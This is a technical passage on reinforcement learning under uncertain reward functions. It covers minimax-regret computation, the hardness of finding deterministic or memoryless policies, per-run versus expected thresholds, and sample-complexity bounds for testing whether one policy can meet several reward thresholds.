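For a fixed policy, regret is convex in the reward function, so the opponent needs only the corners of the polytope. But a box over 50 state-action pairs has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than 10¹⁵. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them by adding reward functions only when they matter:

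1. Solve a linear programme for the policy whose largest regret is smallest against the reward functions and rivals found so far. Call its value δ.
2. Search the whole set for the reward function and rival that give this policy its largest regret.
3. If that regret equals δ, stop. Otherwise add the new pair to the programme and repeat.

In the example with the uncertain action, the procedure might start from "always action 1". The search finds that action 2 could be worth 1, for a regret of 0.5. The programme, which now includes only that possibility, returns "always action 2" with δ = 0. The search then finds that action 2 could be worth 0.4, for a regret of 0.1. The programme now includes both possibilities and returns a policy that takes action 2 with probability 5/6, with δ = 1/12. No reward function in the set gives this policy a regret above 1/12, so the procedure stops.

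Each round also gives lower and upper bounds on the minimax regret. The lower bound is δ, because the programme includes only part of the set, and the upper bound is the regret from step 2, because some policy achieves it. A designer who accepts a regret of ε can therefore stop as soon as the upper bound falls to ε or the lower bound rises above it. In the second case, the reward functions found so far form a finite infeasible list, and the weights from its linear programme prove that no policy is acceptable under all of them.

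Step 2 is the bottleneck. The opponent's choices multiply each other in J(π′, r), which makes the problem non-convex. Regan and Boutilier solve it as a mixed-integer programme, which is a linear programme where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each state-action pair has an unknown that is 1 if the rival takes that action and 0 if not. This exact method was practical only for small environments. On 20 random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the first rounds.

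A faster version allows fractions where the original requires 0s and 1s. The reward function it finds still belongs to the set but may not be the worst one, so a low regret from this approximate search doesn't prove that a policy is acceptable. In random environments, the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. For a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a controller divides computing resources between two servers, each computation took less than three seconds. The programme's δ remains a valid lower limit, so it can still prove that a set is infeasible.

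Regan and Boutilier used these computations to choose which questions to ask a user, each of the form "is this reward at least b?". Their best rule selected a pair that had a wide interval and that the current policy or its rival visited often. In the environments with 50 rewards, this rule brought the minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 answers on average, while 67.8% of the original total interval length remained. A rule that always halved the widest interval reduced the total length to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. On the server problem, regret was almost zero after 200 answers, which covered only about 12% of the 900 pairs. Wide intervals do no harm on pairs that no good policy visits, but the distance bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the widest interval.

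### Listing every policy that could be best

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, report a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every polytope is unlikely. The problem becomes much easier given a list of possible rival policies. The list only needs policies that are optimal for some reward function in the set, because the opponent's best rival is always one of these. For each fixed rival, finding the worst reward function is a linear programme, and Xu and Mannor combine these programmes into a single one.

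Oh and Kim call the policies on this list nondominated, meaning that each is optimal for some reward function in the set. This is unrelated to Pareto dominance. A policy is optimal when no change of action improves it, and these conditions are linear in the rewards. Each policy on the list is therefore optimal in its own polytope, and these polytopes divide up the reward set. Oh and Kim's algorithm starts at any reward function, finds the optimal policy and the boundaries of its region, then crosses each boundary and solves again, until it finds no new policies. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies on the list. πWitness, an earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier, compares each candidate with all the policies found so far, so it slows down as the list grows.

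The list can be very long, up to the number of deterministic policies, so Oh and Kim also tested a shortcut that follows random straight lines through the reward set and collects only the policies whose regions those lines cross. The table gives the average times until the error in minimax regret fell below 10% and below 1%. All environments had five actions, and "dimensions" is the number of independent parameters of the reward functions.

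| States | Dimensions | Policies on the full list | Random lines, below 10% | πWitness, below 10% | Random lines, below 1% | πWitness, below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 31 | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 2.6 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 2.8 s | 81 s | 4.0 s | not within 20 min |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 14 s | 206 s | 26 s | not within 20 min |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 19 s | 147 s | 33 s | not within 20 min |

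At 64 states, one more dimension made the list more than eight times as long. These methods therefore suit reward functions that combine a handful of features, and would be impractical with a separate interval for each of 320 state-action pairs. The random lines also collect many policies that contribute little. In the last row, they needed 575 policies to bring the error below 10%, whereas πWitness needed 56. An incomplete list leaves out some rival policies, so the computed minimax regret never exceeds the true value. Like the fractional shortcut, it can therefore prove infeasibility but not acceptability.

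### Sets without limits

All these regret methods assume that the reward set is bounded. If a set contains a reward function r and all its positive multiples, a policy with any regret under r has unbounded regret over the set, because regret grows in proportion to the rewards. If the set contains two such reward functions with no optimal policy in common, every policy has infinite worst-case regret.

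This happens with rewards inferred from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that explain an expert's behaviour, usually assuming that the expert acts optimally. If a reward function explains the behaviour, so does every positive multiple of it. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) construct a case in which the expert always takes action 1 in the starting state, and the learner must choose a policy for an environment with different transitions. The demonstration fits a reward function that gives 0 in the starting state and k everywhere else. It also fits a second one that, in the starting state, gives k for action 1 and 0 for the other actions. In the new environment, a policy that always takes action 1 has a regret of γk under the first reward function. A policy that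 takes it with probability p below 1 has a regret of at least (1 − p)k under the second. Since k has no upper limit, every policy has unbounded worst-case regret, so the worst-case criterion gives no reason to choose one policy over another.

The usual remedy is to allow only rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias this particular range introduces. Its size is certainly arbitrary. If the original set contains all positive multiples of its members, changing the limits to −2 and 2 doubles the minimax regret.

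Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the average regret over a bounded part of the set instead. The best return J*(r) doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. Because return is linear in the reward function, the policy that is optimal for the average reward function does this. They derive that average, the reward centroid, in closed form, which leaves only one single-reward problem to solve. However, the regret under a particular reward function can still be large unless the whole set lies close to the centroid.

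When a reward set is unbounded but defined by linear inequalities, a policy has finite worst-case regret exactly when it is optimal for every direction in which the set extends without limit. Suppose that running the pump by day is worth at least 0.2 with no upper limit, running it by night is worth between −0.5 and 0.5, and resting is worth 0. Any policy that sometimes rests by day has unlimited regret. A policy that runs the pump every day and half of the nights has a regret of at most 0.25 × 9/19, or about 0.12. Under a fixed-return standard, the missing upper limit makes no difference because only the lower ends of the ranges matter. Running the pump only by day guarantees a return of 0.2 × 10/19, or about 0.11, and no policy guarantees more.

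## When the policy must be deterministic or memoryless

Many of the acceptable policies found so far randomise, which makes them unsuitable for some applications. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) mentions circuits, which may have no source of random numbers. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) adds that random behaviour is hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging, and that manufacturers want every product to have the same design. In healthcare, as Grand-Clément notes, it is hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator should help choose a treatment. Policies that need memory can also be a problem, because some devices have little of it.

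These restrictions can change whether a reward set has an acceptable policy. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state alone. An environment has only finitely many policies that are both deterministic and memoryless, so their return vectors form a set of separate points. Randomising fills in the region between them. In example A with the thresholds (0.7, 0.4), no single action is acceptable, but a mixture of actions 1 and 3 is. Banning randomisation makes no difference if there is only one reward function, or for a box of reward functions with one required return, because some deterministic policy is then among the best.

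### Policy classes that give the same returns

Three classes of policy achieve the same vectors of expected discounted returns: randomised policies that depend on the whole history, randomised memoryless policies, and mixtures, which pick a deterministic memoryless policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. Memory doesn't expand the set of achievable returns because, as before, every occupancy measure belongs to some memoryless policy. Mixtures achieve the same returns because every point of the occupancy polytope is a weighted average of its corners, which correspond to deterministic memoryless policies.

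If a list of n reward functions is feasible, a mixture of at most n deterministic policies is acceptable, however many states there are. This is because some acceptable policy is Pareto-optimal, so its vector of returns lies on a face of the region of achievable vectors, of dimension at most n − 1. By Carathéodory's theorem, the vector is a weighted average of at most n corners of that face. Luo and Pappas give this argument for long-run average costs, but it depends only on the shape of the region, so it also holds for discounted returns. Some lists need all n policies. For example, if there is one state with n actions, and each action has its own reward function with a threshold of 1/n, the mixture must include every action.

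Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the returns of memoryless policies form a convex region, and point out that this also follows from older results on occupancy measures. They report that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the region was irregular. That belief had led people to blame weighted sums of rewards for missing good compromises. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithms, most of which favour deterministic policies and so reach only the corners of the Pareto front. They propose adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as entropy, to the rewards, which favours policies that randomise.

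Memory matters for some other kinds of return. Delgrange and colleagues give an example with two targets, where only the probability of ever reaching each one counts. Deterministic memoryless policies achieve at best (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7). A deterministic policy that acts differently on its first visit to one state achieves (1, 0.8), because it can pursue the second target after reaching the first. Memory also matters for long-run averages. In an environment much like example B, Chatterjee and colleagues describe a policy that spends longer and longer stretches in each state. They define the long-run average as the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, so this policy gets 1 under both reward functions, while the two returns of any memoryless policy add up to only 1.

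### Example B with different thresholds

In example B, where γ is 0.9, reward 1 counts time in state A and reward 2 counts time in state B. If the thresholds are now 0.6 and 0.35, the share x of discounted time in A must lie between 0.6 and 0.65.

No deterministic memoryless policy achieves this. Never leaving A gives x = 1, leaving at once and staying in B gives 0.1, and switching at every step gives about 0.526. As with the earlier thresholds, a memoryless policy can succeed by leaving A with a fixed probability at each step and then staying in B, but the probability must now be between about 0.060 and 0.074.

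A deterministic policy can succeed if it can count time steps. If it spends exactly nine steps in A and then leaves for good, x is 1 − 0.9⁹, and the returns are about 0.613 under reward 1 and 0.387 under reward 2. Eight steps are too few for reward 1, and with ten, the return under reward 2 falls about 0.001 short of the threshold.

Another deterministic policy needs less memory. It stays in A twice and then switches at every step, so

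x = 0.19 + 0.81 × 10/19 ≈ 0.616.

This policy only has to remember whether it has stayed zero, one or two times, so three memory values are enough. Two are too few because they allow only four combinations of state and memory. The agent therefore starts repeating itself within four steps, and none of the possible patterns gives a share between 0.6 and 0.65. The closest is A, B, A repeated forever, with a share of 0.668.

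With unlimited memory, a deterministic policy can reach every share from 0.1 to 1 in this example. At each step it compares the share still needed from A with the weight of that step, and it spends the step in A if the needed share is at least as large. This works whenever γ is at least one half, because the later steps together weigh at least as much as the present one and can make up whatever is missing. With γ = 0.4, some shares are unreachable. The first step, always in A, has a weight of 0.6, the second has 0.24 and the rest together have 0.16, so no deterministic policy has a share strictly between 0.76 and 0.84. A policy that randomises can still reach 0.8.

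Memory can't replace randomising if the important choice comes only once. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent chooses at the start between two states that it can never leave. One state gives reward only under the first reward function, and the other only under the second. With γ = 0.9, a deterministic policy gets (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9), even with memory, while choosing by a fair coin toss gets (0.45, 0.45) in expectation.

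### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

Suppose an executor has to divide three items, worth 3, 3 and 4, between two heirs who each require at least 5. As a decision process, this is a chain of three states. In each state the agent gives one item to one of the heirs and moves on. Each heir's reward function pays the value of the items that heir receives. (For now, the returns are plain totals without discounting.)

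If the agent tosses a coin for each item, each heir's expected total is 5, so the thresholds are feasible. A deterministic policy would have to give each heir exactly 5, because the items are worth 10 in total. But the first heir's total can only be 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 or 10, so no deterministic policy is acceptable. Memory doesn't help, because the agent passes through each state once and a deterministic policy fixes the whole division in advance.

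With a longer list of items, this becomes the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The problem is NP-complete, so solutions are easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds them in polynomial time. A fast test for acceptable deterministic policies would also solve the partition problem. Discounting doesn't make the test easier, because dividing the reward for item i by (1 − γ)γ^(i−1) cancels the discount.

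Chatterjee and colleagues use the same kind of chain in their formal result, with the closely related subset-sum problem, where one group must reach a given total. They prove that testing whether any policy meets all the thresholds takes polynomial time, but testing whether a deterministic memoryless policy does is NP-complete, even with two reward functions. For deterministic policies with memory, they prove that the problem is at least as hard but leave its exact complexity open. Delgrange and colleagues put all the items into a single step. Chance picks an item, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the heirs example, and the agent then chooses one of two targets to go to. The problem is therefore hard even if only the probabilities of reaching two targets matter.

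Some infeasible cases no longer have a certificate of infeasibility. If some weights prove that no policy meets the thresholds, then no deterministic policy does either. But no such weights exist for the heirs. With equal weights, for instance, the best weighted return and the weighted threshold are both 5.

The partition problem is hard only if the numbers are large. For small whole numbers, a program can go through the items one by one and record which totals are possible so far. But with many reward functions, the deterministic problem is hard even if every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, each in its own state, and spends 1% of the time in each state. Each reward function assigns a reward of 1 to one particular answer in each of three decisions, and 0 to everything else. To reach an average reward of 0.01, a deterministic policy must give at least one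 of those three answers. Finding a set of answers that reaches this threshold under every reward function is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An agent that makes every decision by tossing a coin averages 0.015 under each reward function, so it is always acceptable.

The loss from banning randomisation is sometimes small. With two reward functions, the linear programme has a solution that randomises in at most one state. If actions don't affect the transitions, fixing one action in that state changes each return by at most the share of time spent there multiplied by the state's range of rewards. So if no state takes up more than 1% of the time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a feasible list has a deterministic policy within 0.01 of both thresholds. This argument fails if actions affect the transitions. In example B, an acceptable policy randomises only in state A, but the best deterministic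 memoryless policy, which always switches, misses the threshold for reward 1 by about 0.074.

### What exact solvers do

Trying every deterministic memoryless policy is impractical, since Delgrange and colleagues often had more than 10^10,000 of them in their test problems. They use mixed-integer programming instead. For discounted returns, their approach amounts to adding an unknown z(s, a) to the linear programme for each state-action pair. It must be 0 or 1, with

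Σₐ z(s, a) = 1 for every state s,

x(s, a) ≤ z(s, a) for every state and action.

The equation requires one action to be selected in each state, and the inequality limits every other action's share of time to zero. It doesn't restrict the selected action's share, because no share can exceed 1.

A solver typically first lets the z(s, a) be fractions, which gives the ordinary linear programme again. If the margin is negative, no policy is acceptable and the search ends. Otherwise the solver fixes one z(s, a) at 0 and then at 1, and solves both versions. It drops any version with a negative margin and keeps splitting the rest in the same way until it finds a deterministic policy or has no versions left. In the worst case this takes exponential time. Delgrange and colleagues still managed to approximate the Pareto fronts of deterministic policies for 13 benchmarks, including models with tens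 of thousands of states, using the model checker Storm with the commercial solver Gurobi.

The same method can search for deterministic policies with limited memory. It needs an enlarged environment that has a copy of each state for every memory value, where each action also sets the next memory value. A memoryless policy in this environment is a policy with memory in the original one. With three memory values, example B has six states instead of two.

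A simpler method improves a policy one state at a time, which works for a single reward function. Lu and colleagues show that it can get stuck when there are two, even if the policy may randomise. Their example has two states, and the next state is equally likely to be either one, regardless of the action. The two actions give rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. Any change in only one state raises one return and lowers the other. But if the agent spends half its time in each state, shifting 0.1 of the probability to the first action in both states raises the first return by 0.05 and the second by 0.15.

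### Acceptable on average or in every run

A stricter requirement applies the thresholds to the discounted rewards of each run rather than to their expected value. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, call a requirement on individual runs a satisfaction objective and one on expected values an expectation objective. The table shows three policies for example B that meet thresholds of 0.6 and 0.35 on average.

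| Policy | Expected returns | Runs that meet the first threshold | Runs that meet the second | Runs that meet both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave A (probability 7/12) or leave at once (5/12) | (0.625, 0.375) | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Leave A with probability 1/15 at each step | (0.625, 0.375) | 58% | 46% | 4% |
| Leave A after exactly nine steps | (0.613, 0.387) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second policy succeeds only in runs where it happens to leave after exactly nine steps. The third produces the same run every time, because both the policy and the environment are deterministic. In an environment with random transitions, even a deterministic policy can produce some unacceptable runs.

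The relevant column depends on what the reward functions represent. If they belong to two users who are both affected by the result, the last column matters. If they are competing guesses and only one is correct, failing the wrong one does no harm, so the designer needs to look at each threshold separately. The first policy then succeeds in 58% or 42% of runs, depending on which guess is correct.

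A utility function, which turns a vector of returns into a single score, expresses the same distinction more generally. Let the utility be 1 if the returns meet all the thresholds and 0 otherwise. The utility of the expected returns is then 1 if the policy is acceptable on average, while the expected utility of the returns is the share of runs that are acceptable. A policy that is acceptable on average may not be acceptable in most runs, and the reverse is also true. If the agent followed the nine-step policy in 90% of runs and left A at once in the rest, most runs would be acceptable, but the average return under reward 1 would be only about 0.56.

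Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, illustrate the problem with a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A and has three time intervals left. A ride takes one interval, and so does driving to neighbourhood B. The taxi can serve three rides in A, one in each neighbourhood, or two in B. Suppose the utility is the square root of the product of the two numbers of rides. One ride in each neighbourhood gives a utility of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between three rides in A and two in B gives an expected 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B. The utility of these expected returns is about 1.22, but every run has a utility of 0. The coin toss is therefore better than one ride in each neighbourhood if policies are judged by the utility of their expected returns, but worse if they are judged by expected utility.

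The balanced run also needs memory, since the taxi must first serve a ride in A and then, still in A, drive away. To maximise expected utility, an agent generally has to track the time and the rewards collected so far. Peng and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the best policy of this kind for a fixed number of reward functions. Its guarantee requires a smooth utility function, so it doesn't cover strict thresholds, where missing by a tiny amount lowers the utility from 1 to 0. We shouldn't expect a fast exact method for thresholds on each run either. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy with a clock can repeat the actions of any acceptable run, so finding such a run for the heirs is again the partition problem.

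Thresholds on expected returns suit someone like the commuter, whose many runs average out, while thresholds on individual runs suit someone like the patient, whose run happens only once. Individual runs also matter if each run affects different people. Tossing a coin for each item treats the two heirs equally in advance, but with probability 1/4 one of them gets everything.

The difference can shrink when the agent is patient. Suppose the agent in example B chooses its next state at random at every step, with probabilities that make the expected share of time in A 0.625. With γ = 0.9, the standard deviation of that share across runs is about 0.10, four times the distance to either threshold. With γ = 0.999, it is about 0.011, and roughly 98% of runs meet both thresholds. For long-run averages, Brázdil and colleagues prove that both kinds of requirement can be tested in polynomial time. Meeting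 the thresholds exactly in individual runs may require infinite memory, but randomised memoryless policies can come arbitrarily close.

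## Testing when the environment must be learned from data

All the tests so far need exact transition probabilities. Operators of a real pump or robot usually have only a record of what happened after each action, or a simulator that returns one random next state per query. The reward functions and thresholds can still be exact, because people choose them. But the occupancy polytope depends on the unknown probabilities, so we can only estimate the margin (the largest amount by which one policy can exceed all thresholds at once), and every verdict on feasibility has some chance of being wrong.

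### Margins too small to judge

In example B, where the agent starts in state A and divides its time between A and B, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.45 require a share of discounted time in A between 0.5 and 0.55. Suppose each attempt to switch from A to B succeeds with an unknown probability p. An agent that keeps trying to leave A, and then stays in B, spends a share 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p) of discounted time in A, the smallest share any policy can achieve. This share is at most 0.55, and the list is therefore feasible, exactly when p is at least 1/11, or about 0.091.

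If 100 out of 1,000 attempts have worked, the estimate of p is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.0095. The critical value of 0.091 is about one standard error away, so the data don't reliably show whether p is above or below it. After 100,000 attempts with the same success rate, the critical value would be more than nine standard errors away. A small error in a transition probability can also cause a larger error in the returns, because the agent faces the same uncertain step repeatedly. Near p = 0.10, an error of 0.01 in p shifts the lowest possible share of time in A by about 0.025, which is as large as the margin.

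The same reasoning works for any environment. Suppose the estimated return of every policy is within ε of the true one under every reward function. Then the estimate of each policy's smallest surplus over the thresholds is off by at most ε, and so is the estimate of the margin, which is the largest of these smallest surpluses. If the estimated margin is above ε, the list is feasible, and if it is below −ε, the list is infeasible. Between these values, the list could be either. If the true margin is within ε of zero, its estimate can have either sign, and the test is certain to be conclusive only if the true margin is more than 2ε from zero.

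These statements hold with some probability 1 − δ, since any test can give a wrong answer on an unlucky sample. The number of samples needed grows only with log(1/δ), so reducing δ takes relatively few extra samples. Halving ε takes four times as many samples.

Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, study how many samples such a verdict requires in a simpler problem without states. A tester repeatedly picks a point from a known set in d dimensions and observes m noisy scores, each a linear function of the point. The tester must decide whether some point has all its average scores above their thresholds. The scores are unknown rather than the transitions, but the answer again depends on the sign of the margin, Γ. Even a tester who knew the best point and its tightest threshold would need about log(1/δ)/Γ² samples to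 determine that sign. Gangrade and colleagues prove that some problems require at least d/Γ² samples, up to a constant, and give a test that needs about d²/Γ². Their bound depends only logarithmically on the number of thresholds.

Proving infeasibility can take more samples than proving feasibility. With one threshold and a finite list of actions, one good action proves feasibility, but proving infeasibility requires ruling out every action. As δ approaches zero, ruling out ten actions that each fall 0.1 short of the threshold takes ten times as many samples as confirming one action that clears it by 0.1. Gangrade and colleagues point out that for ordinary values of δ, this comparison leaves out the samples needed to find the good action among the others.

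Their test can be run without knowing the margin in advance, because it stops once the evidence is strong enough. A similar approach works for decision processes. The tester starts with a coarse ε and halves it until the estimated margin is further than ε from zero. Each round takes four times as much data as the one before, so all the earlier rounds together take at most a third as much as the last. If the margin is exactly zero, the test may never stop.

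### ApproPO: adjusting the weights after every answer

Estimating all the transition probabilities is practical only if the environment has a manageable number of states. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) avoid this step with ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization), which repeatedly calls an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for a single reward. The agent observes a vector of measurements at each step, and the goal is a policy whose expected discounted measurements fall inside a convex target set. For a list of reward functions, the measurements are the surpluses rᵢ − θᵢ, and the target set consists of all vectors with no negative entries.

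The procedure resembles the earlier loop that tested a list with a single-reward solver. That loop worked out new weights from all the recorded return vectors, while ApproPO only nudges the old weights:

1. Start with some nonnegative weights w on the reward functions.
2. Run the reinforcement learning algorithm on the weighted surplus Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − θᵢ) until it finds a policy whose return is at least about zero.
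3. Run this policy several times and average the results to estimate its surplus under each reward function.
4. If the weighted surplus is negative by more than the possible error, report that the list is infeasible.
5. Otherwise subtract η times each estimated surplus from the corresponding weight, where η is a small step size. Set negative weights to zero, and if the weight vector is longer than 1, shrink it to length 1.
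6. Repeat from step 2. After T rounds, return the mixture that picks one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout.

Step 5 raises the weight of any reward function whose threshold the last policy failed to meet, so that reward function counts for more when the next policy is chosen.

Example A, where actions 1 to 3 have the reward pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), shows how the weights change. Suppose the thresholds are (0.7, 0.4), both weights start at 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the learner always finds the best action for the current weights. It chooses action 3 in the first seven rounds. Each time, action 3 misses the threshold for reward 1 by 0.1 and exceeds the threshold for reward 2 by 0.2, so the weight on reward 1 rises to 0.57 and the weight on reward 2 falls to 0.36. In the eighth round the learner chooses action 1, which lowers the first weight and raises the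 second, and from then on it switches between the two actions. After 100 rounds, the mixture contains 29 copies of action 1 and 71 of action 3. Its returns are 0.716 and 0.426, so it meets both thresholds.

Raising the second threshold to 0.5 makes the list infeasible. In the second round the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, and even the best action has a weighted surplus of −0.002. With exact answers, ApproPO can stop there. If the answers may be off by 0.01 in total, it cannot stop until the seventh round, when the best weighted surplus is −0.012. After ten updates the weights would reach 0.6 and 0.4, where the best surplus is −0.02, the list's margin. They can then keep growing until the weight vector has length 1, which in the same proportions means weights of about 0.83 and 0.55 and a best surplus of about −0.028. No permitted weights give a lower value, so if the possible errors add up to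 more than about 0.028, ApproPO may never detect the conflict.

The mixture approaches the target set because the rule in step 5 is online gradient descent. Over T rounds, the average shortfall under the weights this rule produces is almost as large as it would have been under the fixed weights that maximize it, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Each policy had a weighted surplus of about zero or more under the weights used in its round, since otherwise the procedure would have stopped. No fixed weights can therefore give the average of the policies a large shortfall, so this average lies close to the target set.

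Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that ApproPO either reports infeasibility or returns a mixture whose distance from the target set is at most

(B + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here B is the greatest length of the surplus vector in one step, ε₀ is the learner's permitted shortfall on the weighted surplus, and ε₁ is the error in the estimated surpluses. The formula uses per-step averages; for discounted sums, B has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). No return can miss its threshold by more than this distance. In the example with thresholds (0.7, 0.4), B is about 0.92, so with exact answers 100 rounds guarantee only that the distance is at most 0.09, even though the mixture was already acceptable. The last two terms don't shrink with more rounds, so a poor learner limits how small a distance the method can guarantee.

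A list with a slightly negative margin can still yield a mixture that almost meets the thresholds, so a returned mixture proves only that the thresholds can be met to within the stated distance. A report of infeasibility is reliable only if the learner would have found a policy with a nonnegative weighted surplus if one existed. Neural networks trained by trial and error aren't guaranteed to find one. Miryoosefi and colleagues stop a learner that runs too long without success and call the problem "empirically infeasible", which is a weaker claim than a certificate of infeasibility.

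ApproPO was tested on a small grid world in which a Mars rover must travel from one corner to the opposite one without hitting rocks. One action in twenty is replaced by a random one. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the return, which includes a small penalty for each step, had to be at least −0.17. ApproPO was compared with RCPO, an earlier method that maximises the return subject to the same safety limit, and both used the same underlying learner. Across 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a return similar to RCPO's after a similar amount of experience, about 8,000 steps.

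In a second version, the agent also had to spread its visits over the upper-right half of the grid, staying within a distance of 0.12 from the uniform distribution. RCPO can't enforce this requirement, which limits a distance rather than a single return. ApproPO found a visibly more varied route. To save time, it stored each policy it found with that policy's estimated measurements, and reused an old policy whenever it scored well enough under the new weights. The experiment shows that the method can find policies in a small environment. It provides little evidence of how well the method detects conflicts, because the thresholds for safety and return were chosen so that RCPO could meet them.

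### What each added reward function costs

The guarantee for ApproPO bounds the number of rounds, each of which may need a lot of experience. Other results bound the number of samples directly, and they suggest that long lists of reward functions need little extra data, because every observed transition is informative about all of them.

In the simplest case, a fixed policy is tested against m reward functions. If each of n independent runs gives one number between 0 and 1 per reward function, the chance that at least one of the m averages differs from its expected value by more than ε is at most 2m·exp(−2nε²). To keep this bound constant as m grows, n only needs to grow logarithmically with m.

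Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for finding good policies. Their agent knows M reward functions but not the transition probabilities, and it learns by playing episodes of H steps. It finds a near-optimal policy for each reward function, with an error of at most ε in the total return, after about

SAH³ log M / ε²

episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Going from 10 reward functions to 1,000 triples this number, whereas learning each policy from separate data would multiply it by 100. Chen and Zhang also prove a lower bound with min(log M, S) in place of log M, so no algorithm can do much better unless the list is enormous.

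Like ApproPO, their algorithm puts weights on reward functions, but it uses them to draw one reward function at random at the start of each episode. It then follows the policy that looks best for that reward function. For every reward function, it compares an optimistic estimate of the best return with a cautious estimate of what its policies achieve. The reward functions with the largest gaps get more weight, so the agent practises them more often. The cautious estimates come from fresh episodes, eight for each learning episode, because the data used to choose a policy tend to make it look better than it is.

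An earlier bound in Chen and Zhang's comparison has the same leading term as the new bound, plus a second term of about S⁴A⁴H⁶ log M/ε that the new bound does not have. With 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 100 steps and a total error of 5, the leading term is 2 million episodes before the logarithm, and the second term is more than 10¹⁸.

Wang covers the whole reward hull, meaning all weighted averages of the m known reward functions. The learner has a simulator and samples every state-action pair equally often, then returns a near-optimal policy for any weights that a user chooses later. This takes about SAH³ min(S, log(em))/ε² queries, where H is now the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) and e is about 2.718. Previous bounds for the hull grew in proportion to m. Here the number of queries stops growing with m once log(em) reaches S, because the data then suffice for every possible reward function,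 including those outside the hull.

Both formulas measure errors in total return, which can be as large as H. An error of ε per step is an error of Hε in the total, so replacing ε with Hε cancels two of the three factors of H:

| Result | Rewards served | Samples for an error of ε per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang | M listed functions | SAH log M / ε² episodes of H steps |
| Wang | All weighted averages of m functions | SAH min(S, log(em)) / ε² simulator queries |

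The two rows use different units. A simulator can start from any state, but an agent in an episode has to reach that state first. Chen and Zhang also let the transition probabilities change from step to step, so there are H times as many to learn.

Both results allow a different policy for each reward function. They are directly useful here for setting the thresholds of a maximum-regret standard, which depend on the best return under each reward function. If the estimates of those returns are accurate to within ε, so are the thresholds. The results don't show that one policy meets all the thresholds. In example A, a perfect learner returns action 1 for the first reward function and action 2 for the second. Action 3 has a regret of 0.4 under both, and no policy has a lower maximum regret, but neither fact follows from the two separate solutions.

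The margin can be estimated from the best returns for the rewards in the hull. As the linear programme's dual showed, it is the lowest value of J*(r_w) − Σ wᵢθᵢ over all weights, where J*(r_w) is the best return under the weighted reward r_w. Wang's proof limits the error in the estimates of J*(r_w) for all weights at once. If no error exceeds ε, the estimated margin for given thresholds is within ε of the true one. Data that are enough to find a good policy for each weighted average separately are therefore also enough to decide whether one policy is acceptable under every reward on the list, unless the margin is too close to zero. The separate policies still need not include an acceptable one. They are deterministic, and in example A with thresholds (0.7, 0.4), no deterministic policy is acceptable.

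*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a single policy that must meet several requirements, expressed as d measurements that must fall in a convex set. The best bound it reports is about min(d, S)·SA/ε² samples, multiplied by a power of the episode length. This bound grows in proportion to d until d reaches S, the number of states. It applies to any convex target set, not only a list of thresholds.

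### Why zero violation costs more than a small one

Everything so far allows errors of size ε. Such errors may be unacceptable when a threshold limits accidents, but requiring the final policy to meet the threshold exactly can take many more samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares the two cases for an agent that maximises one reward function subject to a threshold on another. Under relaxed feasibility, the agent may fall short of both the best possible reward and the threshold by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still fall short of the best possible reward by ε but must meet the threshold, with high probability over the data. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses the same distinction for one policy with any number of thresholds.

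In per-step units, the bounds from Vaswani and colleagues become

- relaxed feasibility: SAH/ε² simulator queries,
- strict feasibility: SAH/(ε²ζ²) simulator queries,

apart from constants and logarithms. The number ζ, called the Slater constant, is the largest amount by which any policy can exceed the threshold. It equals the margin of a list that contains only the constrained reward function. The relaxed bound is the same as for a problem with no threshold at all. The strict one is 1/ζ² times as large, or 400 times for ζ = 0.05, and a matching lower bound shows that no cleverer method can avoid this.

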